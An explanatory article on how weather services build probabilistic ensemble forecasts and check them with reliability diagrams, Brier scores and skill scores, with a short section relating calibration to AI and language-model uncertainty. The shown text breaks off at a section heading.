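# What weather ensemble forecasting teaches about communicating AI uncertainty

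## Why weather services began to forecast with probabilities

Ensemble forecasting means running a weather forecast many times, from slightly different estimates of the present state of the atmosphere, and estimating the chance of rain or gales from the share of runs that produce them. The main European and American forecasting centres have worked this way since 1992, and many others have followed. Weather services have also made a habit of checking their probabilities against what happened, correcting them, keeping the record, and looking for words and numbers that a farmer or an airport can act on. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a related problem, because their systems' answers and forecasts are sometimes wrong, and users need to know how far to trust each one.

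### How a computer forecast works, and why errors grow

A computer forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere as it is now. Forecasters divide the air into a grid of boxes and give each box a temperature, a pressure, a humidity and a wind, using measurements where they have them and a recent forecast where they don't. The equations of physics then supply the rate at which each of these numbers is changing. The computer multiplies each rate by a short interval, adds the result to the old value, and so arrives at the atmosphere a few minutes later:

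new state = old state + (rate of change × time step)

It repeats this until it reaches next Tuesday. Nothing in the procedure is random, so the same starting numbers always lead to the same forecast.

In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1963) applied a refined version of this step-by-step method to only three equations, which described a layer of fluid warmed from below. Although the heating was constant, the fluid kept reversing its direction of circulation at intervals that showed no pattern.

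Lorenz also had a general argument for why such a system is hard to predict. If its values stay within bounds, it must eventually come back very close to an earlier state. If small differences stayed small, it would then more or less repeat its history. So small differences must grow in a bounded system that never settles into repetition. The atmosphere does not appear to repeat itself, and nobody can measure it exactly, so Lorenz concluded that no method can forecast the sufficiently distant future in detail. He could not tell from this argument whether that meant a few days ahead or a few centuries.

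A pocket calculator is enough to watch the growth happen. Take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it by 4x(1−x), and do the same to the result. Here are two runs whose starting points differ by one part in a thousand (the gaps are taken before rounding):

| Step | Started at 0.300 | Started at 0.301 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3010 | 0.0010 |
| 1 | 0.8400 | 0.8416 | 0.0016 |
| 2 | 0.5376 | 0.5332 | 0.0044 |
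| 3 | 0.9943 | 0.9956 | 0.0012 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0176 | 0.0049 |
| 5 | 0.0879 | 0.0692 | 0.0187 |
| 6 | 0.3208 | 0.2576 | 0.0632 |
| 7 | 0.8716 | 0.7650 | 0.1066 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.7190 | 0.2714 |

After eight steps one run is at 0.448 and the other at 0.719, so a forecast that started from a measurement of 0.300 when the true value was 0.301 would be worthless. Lorenz used a closely related rule, which doubles any number below one half and, for a number above one half, doubles its distance from 1. Under that rule an error doubles at every step, so after k steps it is 2ᵏ times its original size, as long as it remains small. With 4x(1−x), errors double on average rather than at every step, so measuring the start ten times more accurately extends the forecast by only a little over three steps.

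At the third step the gap shrank, because both numbers were near one half, where the rule brings nearby numbers closer together. How fast an error grows depends on the state of the system at the time. The same is true of weather, which is the main reason forecasters cannot attach one standard margin of error to every forecast.

*An Ensemble Forecasting Primer* (Sivillo, Ahlquist and Toth, 1997) reports that in 1969 Lorenz estimated an average limit of about ten days for predicting the largest weather patterns in the real atmosphere, and that by 1997 newer estimates had extended it by perhaps a few days. Smaller features become unpredictable much sooner, and a single thunderstorm may be unpredictable two hours ahead.

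### From a forecaster's judgement to an ensemble

The American public received rain probabilities well before any weather service ran ensembles. A private company, the Travelers Weather Service, began issuing them in Hartford, Connecticut, in 1955. Government forecasters in Los Angeles and San Francisco followed in the next two years, and the national weather service started a nationwide programme in 1965, according to Winkler and Murphy (1975), in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*. Previously, forecasters either predicted "rain today" outright or used a phrase such as "a slight chance of rain", which didn't specify how likely rain was.

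*Final Report on Precipitation Probability Test Programs* (Diemer, 1966) reprints a June 1965 memorandum that gives the official reasoning. In it, George Cressman, who directed the government's meteorological services, wrote that forecasts would continue to contain errors and that the public should be told how large to expect them to be. He thought probabilities were the most practical way to do this, since he expected detailed performance statistics to confuse most people.

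Forecasters looked at the charts and any available statistical aids, then used their judgement to pick one of thirteen permitted values between 0 and 100%. The instructions described this as "mainly subjective". Many western stations had practised in the winter of 1965–66 on forecasts that were not released outside the service, so the nationwide start was less sudden than the date suggests. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, recall some early resistance from forecasters and the public, which had largely faded by the early 1970s. Murphy and Winkler (1977) reviewed American results in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* and found that forecasters could give probabilities that matched how often the events occurred.

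Meanwhile theorists were asking how a computer might produce a probability. Lewis (2005), in *Roots of ensemble forecasting*, recounts that the British meteorologist Eric Eady raised doubts about forecasting a single future in the early 1950s. Edward Epstein developed a method that addressed those doubts in *Stochastic dynamic prediction* (1969). He kept the deterministic equations but replaced the single starting state with a probability distribution over possible starting states, then computed how that distribution changes over time. On a small set of equations, this method gave clearly smaller average errors than a single forecast and also showed how uncertain the forecast was.

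Following even the simplest features of a distribution takes a lot of computation, because a computer must track how the error in each variable correlates with the error in every other. A model with a million variables has about half a trillion such pairs. In 1974 the physicist Cecil Leith examined a method that needed less computation. It drew a handful of plausible starting states, ran the ordinary forecast from each, and treated the results as a sample from the distribution. According to Sivillo and colleagues' summary of the finding, roughly ten forecasts seemed enough to bring real improvement at six to ten days ahead.

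An ensemble is a collection of forecasts for the same time, and each forecast in it is a member. An ensemble can be made without computers. Before D-Day, the Allies drew on three independent forecasting teams that used different techniques, and Sivillo and colleagues count that as an ensemble. If three friends each guess how long the drive to the coast will take, their guesses are an ensemble too.

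The spread of an ensemble is how far its members differ. If the three friends guess 115, 120 and 125 minutes, the spread is small. If they guess 80, 120 and 200, it is large, and it would be wise to leave early. The calculator rule shows how spread grows. If a third run, started at 0.299, is added to the two in the table, the members are at 0.993, 0.994 and 0.996 after three steps, and any of them would serve as the forecast. After eight steps they are at 0.192, 0.448 and 0.719. By then, someone who knew the starting value only to within 0.001 either way could predict very little. The ensemble would show this, whereas a single run would have given 0.448 with no warning.

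The UK Met Office began running a regular ensemble of seven forecasts for monthly forecasting in November 1985. In *The ECMWF ensemble prediction system* (2018), Tim Palmer, who worked on the Met Office system, says he believes it was the first real-time ensemble system based on models of the atmosphere. Extending ensembles to forecasts of a few days met more opposition. At the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which several European states set up in the 1970s to forecast about ten days ahead, some staff argued that the weather was predictable over that range anyway. They wanted to use the computing time to improve the single forecast, and expected the occasional disastrous forecast to disappear as the model improved.

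Palmer answered that the two-week limit people had in mind was an average. On some days errors grow rapidly long before then, and a sharper model may even make this worse because it reproduces the instability more faithfully. The storm that struck southern England in October 1987 became the standard example because the forecast missed it even hours before it arrived. Other researchers at the time hoped to keep issuing a single forecast, along with a prediction of its accuracy. Palmer thought this would have helped little in 1987, because people would have learned that a forecast of fairly quiet weather was unreliable, but not that hurricane-force gusts were possible. Some members of an ensemble might have contained the storm.

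On 7 December 1992 the US National Meteorological Center, now part of the National Centers for Environmental Prediction, began running ten-day ensembles. Later that month ECMWF began running its own ten-day ensembles, with 33 members, three times a week. ECMWF dates its operational ensemble from then, while Sivillo and colleagues describe the runs as experimental until they became daily in May 1994. The two large centres disagreed about how to choose the starting states, which took years of work, but both had accepted that a forecast should include its uncertainty.

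### What makes a probability good

A forecast of an 80% chance of rain cannot be right or wrong on a single day, because it also gives a one-in-five chance that the day stays dry. Such forecasts have to be tested in large numbers. *25 years of ensemble forecasting at ECMWF* (Buizza and Richardson, 2017) defines a set of forecasts as calibrated, or reliable, if the events given an 80% probability happen 80% of the time. Similarly, a friend who says they are "90% sure" of being on time is calibrated if they arrive on time on about nine in ten of those occasions.

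Calibration alone is easy to achieve. The base rate of an event, which meteorologists call its climatology, is how often it happens over the long run. Diemer's report uses the example of rain in Salt Lake City in February, which has a base rate of 20%. Someone could forecast a 20% chance of rain there every day in February, without looking at any weather data, and be calibrated over the years.

A forecaster who looks at the charts can give more useful forecasts than a constant 20%. Over 100 February days, 20 of them wet, this forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on 20 days and 5% on the other 80. Rain falls on 16 of the 20 days (80%) and 4 of the 80 (5%), so these forecasts are perfectly calibrated too. A roofer can use them to open up a roof on one of the 5% days. The constant 20% might help the roofer decide whether to take on roof work in February at all, but not which day to choose.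 Palmer and colleagues (2006), in *Ensemble prediction*, give a base-rate forecast an economic value of zero, on a scale where a perfect forecast scores 1, because they assume that the user already knows the base rate.

The charts added sharpness, which is how close a forecast's probabilities are to 0 or 100%, or how narrow its ranges are. Sharpness is useful only if the forecasts stay calibrated. A forecaster who gives 0 or 100% every day is as sharp as possible, but will be badly calibrated unless those forecasts are almost always right. Buizza and Richardson aim for an ensemble that is as sharp as it can be while staying reliable.

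How sharp a forecast can be depends on how far ahead it looks. In the western trials that Diemer reports, station forecasters improved on the base rate, as measured by squared error, by an average of 21% in the first 36 hours but only 6% between 36 and 72 hours. Forecasters had instructions to move their probabilities towards the base rate as the range lengthened. According to the same instructions, a probability means little without its base rate. At a station where rain falls on 4% of occasions, a forecast of 20% is five times the normal chance and a fairly strong statement, although most people would probably not take an umbrella.

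### What "AI uncertainty" covers

These terms apply to AI systems as well, but "AI uncertainty" can refer to three rather different things.

A machine-learned weather model is the kind of AI most similar to the forecasts described so far. It learns from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another, instead of calculating the changes from the equations of physics. Its uncertainty is a range of possible outcomes, such as temperatures in Madrid on Thursday, and a thermometer reading that day shows which one occurred.

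A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. With further training, it can answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. Most people now encounter this further-trained kind in a chatbot.

A language model's confidence usually concerns a fact that is already settled. Lorenz's paper appeared in 1963 whatever the model outputs, so the uncertainty is about whether the model's answer is correct. The model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Language models have no obvious equivalent of a small error in measuring the atmosphere that grows day by day, so it isn't clear in advance that running a model many times would reveal its errors as an ensemble does. Palmer's complaint about the 1987 storm may apply more directly, because a reader who sees 60% beside an answer learns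 that it could be wrong but not what the alternatives are.

A language model can also give a probability for a future event, such as a central bank cutting interest rates before June. This looks much more like a weather forecast, because the outcome is not yet determined. But it may not be known for months, and the next question may have little in common with the last.

The forecasters of 1965 had several advantages. They were predicting a precisely defined event, at least a hundredth of an inch of rain in the official gauge between stated hours. They forecast it up to four times a day, learned the outcome within three days, and knew the base rate for nearly every station. Some uses of AI offer all of these advantages, but many offer hardly any. The question is therefore which of the weather services' practices carry over to AI systems, and what each needs to work there.

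## How a weather ensemble is built

The members of an ensemble should differ from one another by about as much as forecasts turn out to be wrong. According to Buizza and Richardson, the average spread in a reliable ensemble equals the average error of the ensemble mean, which is the average of all the members. An ensemble with less spread is underdispersed, and anyone who relies on it will be overconfident. An ensemble with more spread is overdispersed, and its forecasts are vaguer than they need to be.

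For most of their history, weather ensembles had too little spread. Houtekamer (2011), in *The Use of Multiple Parameterizations in Ensembles*, takes too little spread as a sign that an ensemble's builders have missed some major source of error. Builders of physics-based ensembles have looked for such sources first in the starting state and then in the model itself, whereas machine-learned ensembles get much of their spread from training.

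### Two early failures

In 1979 Tony Hollingsworth of ECMWF tried the most obvious method. He estimated the errors in the model's starting state, added random numbers of about that size, and ran the model from the altered states. Meteorologists call these alterations perturbations. *20 years of ensemble prediction at ECMWF* (Barkmeijer, Buizza and colleagues, 2013) reports that the perturbations shrank, so the runs stayed too alike to be useful, although runs of a chaotic system should move apart.

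Part of the reason was that weather models smooth out features only a few grid boxes across, including noise that changes from one grid point to the next. But most random disturbances would not grow quickly in a better model either, because only a few of the vast number of ways to disturb the atmosphere grow fast. Toth and Kalnay (1995), in *Ensemble Forecasting at NMC and the Breeding Method*, explain that random errors tend to decay at first and take a day or two to turn into patterns that grow.

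Suppose, for example, that a disturbance can take 100 independent forms, of which one doubles in size every day and the other 99 halve. A random perturbation contains a little of each, so nearly all of it shrinks. The table compares it with a perturbation of the same initial size that consists only of the growing form. Size here is the square root of the sum of the squared components.

| Day | Random perturbation | Growing form only |
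|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 8 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 16 |

The random perturbation doesn't pass its original size until the fourth day, and by then the other is ten times as large. A modern forecast model has around a billion variables instead of 100, and no centre can run enough random members to cover them. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) warns that when a randomly perturbed ensemble has a small spread, a forecaster can't tell whether the weather is unusually predictable or the perturbations missed the directions in which the real error is about to grow.

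American forecasters tried to get variety with less computing by collecting forecasts for the same day that had started at different times, such as the nine a centre had issued at six-hour intervals over the past two days. This is called a lagged ensemble. Its members differ for realistic reasons, but the oldest lacks the last two days of observations. Buizza and Richardson report that the method worked reasonably well beyond about a week and poorly at shorter range.

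The Met Office's seven-member monthly ensemble was also lagged, with members started twelve hours apart. According to Palmer, the age of the oldest member hardly mattered at a range of a month. But for forecasts of a few days, he wanted at least 30 members to estimate probabilities without large sampling errors. Even at six-hour intervals, the oldest of 30 would be more than a week old. A useful ensemble had to start all its members from the latest information and make them differ in the ways that errors grow.

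### Perturbations chosen to grow

ECMWF's solution was to calculate which perturbations would grow fastest over a set time. These are called singular vectors. If x is a small perturbation to the starting state, a simplified (linear) version of the forecast model gives the perturbation Mx that it will have become by the end of that time. Its growth is

growth = size of Mx ÷ size of x

The first singular vector is the perturbation x that grows the most. The second is the one that grows the most among perturbations at right angles to the first, and so on. ECMWF measures a perturbation's size by its energy and its growth over 48 hours.

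In the example above, the first singular vector is the form that doubles. The atmosphere is less straightforward, as Palmer discovered while studying a simple model of it. The standard stability test looks for patterns that grow while keeping their shape. Palmer compared two flows, and his perturbations grew most in the one that was more stable by this test. For some weeks he suspected a bug in his program.

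A combination of patterns can grow even while every pattern in it fades. For example, two patterns of nearly the same shape, with strengths of 10 and −9, almost cancel and leave about 1. If the first fades to 9 over a day and the second fades faster, to −4.5, the remainder grows to about 4.5. It eventually fades too, but a forecast can go badly wrong in the meantime. Singular vectors capture this temporary growth. They also tend to start as small features and become large weather systems within two days, so the model's smoothing does not remove them as it did Hollingsworth's noise.

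The calculation needs a second program, the adjoint, which works backwards from a change in the forecast to the changes in the starting state that would cause it. Palmer says that no other operational centre had one at the time. The US centre, now called NCEP, chose a method called breeding, which needs only the ordinary forecast model. Toth and Kalnay describe it in five steps:

1. Add a small, arbitrary perturbation to today's starting state.
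2. Run the model for a short period, such as a day, with and without the perturbation.
3. Subtract one forecast from the other.
4. Scale the difference down to the size of the original perturbation, keeping its shape.
5. Add it to the next day's starting state, and go back to step 2.

With the 100 forms above, each cycle quadruples the ratio of the growing form to the rest. After three days, the growing form accounts for almost 99% of the perturbation's size. Toth and Kalnay found that three or four days were also enough in a full weather model. By 1994, the US centre was running seven breeding cycles side by side.

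Breeding imitates data assimilation, in which forecasters estimate the starting state by correcting a recent short forecast with new observations. Some errors grow during the short forecast. The observations reduce these errors but don't remove them, so they grow again in the next forecast. Toth and Kalnay therefore argued that bred perturbations resemble errors that the starting state probably contains. They argued that singular vectors would grow faster for a while but were less likely to be present as errors. Adding a fast-growing perturbation where there is no real error can make the ensemble mean worse.

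Palmer disagreed. Breeding shrinks the whole perturbation by the same factor, whereas observations correct large features well but barely reduce errors smaller than the gaps in the observing network. He thought singular vectors more faithfully represented those small errors and their later growth into large ones.

Some evidence supports each side. In Toth and Kalnay's trials, the mean of ten bred forecasts beat the mean of a randomly perturbed ensemble and compared well with a single forecast at twice the horizontal resolution. Palmer shows that in 2017 ECMWF's spread matched its error closely, while the NCEP and Met Office ensembles, which used no singular vectors, were underdispersed. The centres also differed in many other ways, so stronger evidence comes from ECMWF's own ensemble, which became strongly underdispersed without its singular vectors. But ECMWF sets the amplitude of these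 vectors by trial to give adequate spread, so the close match is partly the result of tuning.

### Perturbing the observations

Canada's weather service took a third approach. It ran the whole data assimilation process several times in parallel, adding different random noise to the observations each time. A temperature reading of 12.0°C might enter one run as 12.4°C and another as 11.7°C, with the size of the changes depending on how accurate such readings usually are. Buizza and Richardson date the ensemble to 1995, while the service's own web page, *Canadian ensemble forecasts*, gives 24 January 1996 as the start of daily operation.

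The noise is as random as Hollingsworth's, but it passes through many short forecasts before the ensemble starts, so the parts that can grow have already begun to grow. The Canadians randomized much more than the observations. *The Canadian approach to ensemble prediction* (Houtekamer, 2017) describes their rule as choosing at random among the possible alternatives wherever a component is uncertain. A single ensemble member may need around a million random numbers.

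Since June 2010 ECMWF has combined a similar "ensemble of data assimilations" with singular vectors. The version that entered service on 12 May 2026 prepares 50 perturbed estimates of the atmosphere and adds to each a random mixture of singular vectors, drawn from the leading 50 for each hemisphere outside the tropics and a few more around any tropical cyclones. A 51st member, the control, starts from the unperturbed best estimate. The perturbed estimates represent errors that have grown by the start of the forecast, and the singular vectors represent those likely to dominate from about the second day. ECMWF's experiments show that singular vectors are still needed because the perturbed estimates don't yet cover every source of error.

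Building an ensemble can also easily create a member that could not exist. The 50 estimates do not include the latest observations, so ECMWF shifts them all until their average matches its best estimate. When a cyclone's position differed slightly between estimates, this shift could produce a storm with two centres. *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1* (Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling, 2025) shows this happening to Tropical Cyclone Freddy in February 2023. The 2026 version applies the shift only to large-scale features, which removes the second centre.

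### Errors in the model itself

Even with perfectly chosen starting states, an ensemble would be underdispersed if every member ran on the same imperfect model. Three friends who estimate a driving time from the same old map, which doesn't show that a bridge has closed, may agree closely and all be an hour short.

In Palmer's account, the early ECMWF ensemble was somewhat underdispersed by day 7 outside the tropics and very underdispersed by day 3 within them. Larger starting perturbations could have corrected the spread at day 7 but would have made it too large in the first few days, so the ensemble needed a source of error that acted throughout the forecast.

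The main candidate was the treatment of processes too small for the model's grid. A model that cannot represent a single thunderstorm estimates the overall effect of storms from the average temperature and humidity of each grid box, using a formula called a parametrisation. But boxes with the same averages can contain different storms, so even a good formula will often be somewhat wrong.

One remedy is to use several models, or several versions of one. The Canadian ensemble began with eight versions of a single model and in 1999 added eight versions of another. *Status of the Global EPS at Environment Canada*, by Houtekamer, Charron and colleagues, describes a later system whose members used four different formulas for deep convection, the process behind thunderstorms. This increased the spread where the model was uncertain and improved the ensemble mean. But each member then has its own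 systematic errors, which users have to correct separately.

Another method is to keep the formulas and vary the numbers in them. Palmer considered this "quite preposterous" as a way to represent all of a formula's uncertainty. He had helped write a formula for the drag that mountains exert on the air and had based it on the simplest available theory. Changing its constants could not restore what the theory left out. His colleague Martin Miller objected that the formulas for storms, cloud, radiation and turbulence have to balance one another, and that changing one number could upset the balance.

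Palmer and Miller instead left the formulas alone and multiplied their combined output by a random number, r:

new state = old state + (rate from the resolved flow + r × rate from the formulas) × time step

In the Canadian version, r averages 1, has a standard deviation of 0.23, and stays between 0.5 and 1.5. If the formulas would warm a grid box by 0.2°C in an hour, one member might warm it by 0.15°C and another by 0.26°C. The value of r changes gradually across the map and over a few hours. Meteorologists call the rates of change "tendencies" and the method "perturbed tendencies" or "stochastic physics". ECMWF introduced it in October 1998 and published the details in 1999. Palmer reports that with a refined version, probability forecasts in the tropics remained as good as before for about four days longer.

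In November 2024 ECMWF replaced the single multiplier with separate random variations of 27 uncertain elements inside the formulas, aiming for similar skill with better physical consistency. This was a partial return to the approach that Palmer and Miller had rejected, although each element now varies randomly across the map and over time.

A fourth method, stochastic backscatter, returns some of the energy that models lose at small scales. ECMWF dropped it from its main ensemble in June 2018. According to *Introduction to the special issue on "25 years of ensemble forecasting"* (Buizza, 2018), it brought no significant improvement and required about 2.5% more computation.

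These methods can make an ensemble's spread too large. Polichtchouk and colleagues report that the 2024 scheme did this for surface winds in ECMWF's ensemble, producing some spurious extremes, and that the next upgrade cut the spread by 15%. Houtekamer and colleagues say they could adjust the size of their random terms until forecasts of many variables were almost perfectly reliable, though problems remained near the ground and in the tropics. Such tuning is sensible for a forecasting service, but it means that good calibration does not prove that an ensemble includes the right sources of error.

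### How many members are enough

Each extra member requires another run of the model, and a forecast has to be ready within about an hour to be of much use. A centre can instead use the same computing time for a finer grid. In June 2018, the seven global ensembles that Buizza lists had between 14 and 50 perturbed members each.

The benefit of each extra member falls quickly. In an ideal ensemble, the real weather behaves like one more member, drawn from the same distribution as the others. If that distribution has variance σ², the outcome differs from its centre by σ² on average (in squared terms), and the mean of M members differs from the centre by σ²/M. The expected squared error of the ensemble mean is therefore

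σ² + σ²/M = σ² × (1 + 1/M)

This is 2σ² for one member, 1.1σ² for ten, and 1.02σ² for 50. Adding members can't bring it below σ², so ten achieve nine-tenths of the possible improvement over one. This agrees with Leith's early finding that about ten members were enough for a good mean.

A good probability distribution requires more members. Buizza and Richardson report clear gains between 10 and about 50 members for weather patterns a few hundred kilometres across, and smaller gains after that. In *How many ensemble members are desirable?*, Leutbecher found that a common score for whole distributions is also roughly proportional to 1 + 1/M in tests with up to 200 members. Going from 50 members to 100 improves the score by about 1%, and going down to 20 worsens it by about 3%. ECMWF has kept 50 perturbed members in its main ensemble since December 1996, although its forecasts for the weeks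 beyond that ensemble's range have had 100 since 2023.

Extra members matter more for rare events. If a storm has a 2% chance of occurring, there is a 36% chance (0.98^50) that no member of an ideal 50-member ensemble will show it. With 100 members, this falls to 13%. Craig (2023) shows that, for large ensembles, the sampling error of a probability shrinks with the square root of the number of members, so halving the error takes four times as many members. Someone who would act on a 2% risk therefore has much more to gain from a larger ensemble than someone who would act only at 50%.

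Smith and Machete found that at some forecast ranges the information was still increasing at 128 and 256 members. They warn that model errors eventually limit what more members can add. A very large ensemble estimates the model's distribution precisely, but that distribution may be centred in the wrong place.

### Combining centres' ensembles

Pooling the ensembles of several centres can bring in differences that no single centre would have thought of. Suppose two forecasts have errors of the same average size, with mean square σ², and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The mean squared error of their average is then

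σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging halves this figure if the errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), but if they are identical (ρ = 1), averaging any number of forecasts leaves it unchanged.

Houtekamer and colleagues found that the American and Canadian ensembles were of similar quality. Combining them gained about one day, so a combined forecast for day 7 was roughly as good as a separate one for day 6. Their errors must have been at least partly independent. Their different models may not have been the only reason, because according to ECMWF's documentation, disagreements between two centres' forecasts usually come from their estimates of the starting state. Several centres deposit their ensembles in a shared archive, which lets researchers test other combinations.

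Different models can make the same mistakes, so the number of models in an ensemble is a poor guide to how much independent information it contains. Palmer gives the example of a 2016 American experiment in which a 20-member ensemble of several regional models forecast strong radar echoes, a sign of heavy showers, about a day ahead. The organisers called the results "very underdispersive", meaning that the outcome fell outside the range of the members too often. The models must have been making many of the same mistakes.

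### From members to a probability

Forecasters turn an ensemble into a probability by counting the members that predict an event. If 31 of ECMWF's 51 members predict more than 5 mm of rain in Istanbul on Friday, the raw probability is 31/51, or 61%. Forecasters can use the same members to calculate the chance of more than 20 mm, or of rain together with strong wind, without running the model again.

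Forecasters can also sort the members into groups with similar weather. On 27 July 2017, ECMWF's procedure divided the 51 forecasts of the pressure pattern over Europe into groups of 31, 11 and 9, and showed a typical member of each. The groups differed little over Turkey, so a forecaster in Istanbul could be fairly confident about the general pattern there several days ahead. Palmer had wanted this kind of information for the 1987 storm.

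Even if 61% of the members are wet, the chance of rain may not be 61%. Sampling alone gives that figure a standard error of about seven percentage points, even in a perfect ensemble. Systematic errors can matter more. Suppose the model produces 20% too much rain, so that a forecast of 6 mm means 5 mm. If 8 of the 31 wet members have between 5 and 6 mm, only 23 should count, and the probability drops to 45%. In an underdispersed ensemble, where the members vary too little, all 51 may be wet on days when the real chance is only 90%. The model also averages rainfall over a grid box several kilometres wide, so its figure can differ from what a gauge collects at one spot.

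Forecasters can correct for much of this afterwards, but they first have to know how often it has rained when about 61% of the members predicted rain.

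## How forecast probabilities are checked against outcomes

A forecaster can collect past forecasts in which about 61% of the ensemble members predicted rain and count how often it rained. Repeating this for every other probability and plotting the results gives a reliability diagram, the basic tool of forecast verification.

### The reliability diagram

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes how to draw a calibration curve. An analyst collects many forecasts along with their outcomes and groups forecasts with similar probabilities, such as 60 to 69%. The analyst then plots how often the event happened in each group against the group's average forecast.

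The points for calibrated forecasts lie close to the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the event happened less often than forecast. If the curve is flatter than the diagonal, below it at high probabilities and above it at low ones, the forecaster is overconfident in both directions. The curve for one set of 4,138 American rain forecasts, published in 1962, had this shape.

In 1951, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City made 1,095 forecasts in which their probabilities of rain were too high through most of the range. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspect a natural form of hedging, since people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet without one.

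A reliability diagram can also reveal a bad assumption in a computer forecast. *Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created From Hourly Probabilities* (2026) tests a neural network's forecasts of rain totals over six hours. The researchers compared these with simpler forecasts that treated each hour's rain as independent of the hour before. The points for the simpler forecasts fell below the diagonal over most of the range. Wet hours tend to come together, so treating them as independent spreads small amounts of rain over too many six-hour periods and makes the total seem more likely to exceed a threshold than it is.

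### The Brier score

A diagram doesn't say which of two forecasters did better overall. For that, meteorologists mostly use a score that Glenn Brier published in 1950:

Brier score = average of (f − x)²

The Brier score for a single forecast is (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An 80% forecast of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

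Squaring the error matters because it makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p but announces q. The score they should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

and since only (q − p)² depends on the announcement, the expected score is lowest when q = p. Statisticians call any score with this property a proper scoring rule.

Without the squaring, forecasters would no longer minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. If the penalty were simply the distance between the forecast f and the outcome x, a forecaster who believed in a 70% chance of rain would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%. A weather service that scored its staff this way would encourage them to overstate their certainty.

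The logarithmic score is another, harsher proper rule. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is infinite for anyone who rules out an event that then occurs. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) compares four institutions' forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.184, slightly better than the 0.193 of Trinity College Dublin's. But the agency's logarithmic score was infinite, because at least once it was completely certain and wrong. Whether that should disqualify a forecaster depends on how people use the forecasts.

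Proper scores can't remove a forecaster's other reasons for reporting a probability different from the one they believe. In *Probability Forecasts*, Murphy and Winkler (1974) report a survey of 689 American forecasters. About half were influenced by how they thought the public interpreted their numbers. Some moved their forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and others moved them towards the base rate.

A Murphy diagram can reveal habits in how forecasters choose probabilities. It plots a forecaster's average penalty separately for people who would act at a 5% risk, at 10%, and so on. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) plotted this for official thunderstorm forecasts and found that the penalty spiked at 28%. The meteorologists had regularly kept their highest probabilities below 30%, so anyone who would act only at a higher probability would hardly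 ever have been warned.

### What a good or bad score is made of

In 1973 Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score can be split into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution

To calculate them, put all the forecasts with the same probability into one group. Let f be the probability in a group, o the frequency of the event in that group, and b the frequency of the event over all the forecasts. Then, averaging over forecasts,

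- uncertainty = b(1 − b)
- reliability = average of (f − o)²
- resolution = average of (o − b)²

Uncertainty depends only on the weather and is largest for an event that happens half the time. Reliability measures how far the points on the reliability diagram lie from the diagonal, so despite the name, a larger value is worse. Resolution improves the score when the forecasts sort the days into groups in which the event occurs more or less often than usual.

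Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance on each of 50 days, and it happens on 35 of them (70%). On another 50 days the forecaster gives it a 10% chance, and it happens on 15 (30%). The table compares these forecasts with the same forecasts relabelled as 70% and 30%, and with a constant forecast of 50%.

| | 90% and 10% | Relabelled 70% and 30% | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
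| Reliability (penalty) | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution (credit) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

This forecaster's Brier score is no better than that of someone who says 50% every day, even though the event was more than twice as common on the 90% days as on the 10% days. The forecaster can tell likelier days from less likely ones, but exaggerates the difference enough to cancel the whole benefit in the score. Replacing the stated probabilities with the frequencies observed after past forecasts recovers that benefit and requires no meteorology. This correction can't do the same for the constant 50% forecast, which doesn't distinguish between days.

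The example also separates resolution from sharpness. The original forecasts are sharper than the relabelled ones, but their resolution is the same.

In *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98*, Wilks found that the US center's seasonal outlooks showed very low skill. They had strong cool and dry biases, apparently because those years were warmer and wetter than the 1961–90 baseline. The temperature outlooks still had substantial resolution, meaning that outcomes given higher probabilities happened more often, even though the probabilities themselves were wrong.

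### Skill against the base rate

A Brier score means little without knowing how difficult the forecasts were. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) compares rain forecasts for 12-hour periods with others for 24-hour periods. In the cool season, rain fell in about 22% of the shorter periods and 31% of the longer ones. Always forecasting these base rates would have scored about 0.17 on the first set and 0.21 on the second, so the 24-hour forecasters could have had a worse Brier score just because their periods were harder to forecast.

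The usual remedy is a skill score, which measures the improvement over always giving the base rate:

skill = 1 − (Brier score ÷ uncertainty) = (resolution − reliability) ÷ uncertainty

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, or 100%. Always forecasting the base rate gives a skill of zero, and forecasts worse than that have negative skill. In the example above, the 90% and 10% forecasts have no skill, while the relabelled forecasts have a skill of 16%.

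The reliability diagram can also show skill. *On the reliability of Seasonal Climate Forecasts* (2013) draws a "no-skill line" halfway between the diagonal and the horizontal line at the base rate. Groups of forecasts between this line and the diagonal raise the skill score. The 90% forecasts lie on the no-skill line because their observed frequency of 70% is midway between 90% and the base rate of 50%.

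### How well American forecasters did

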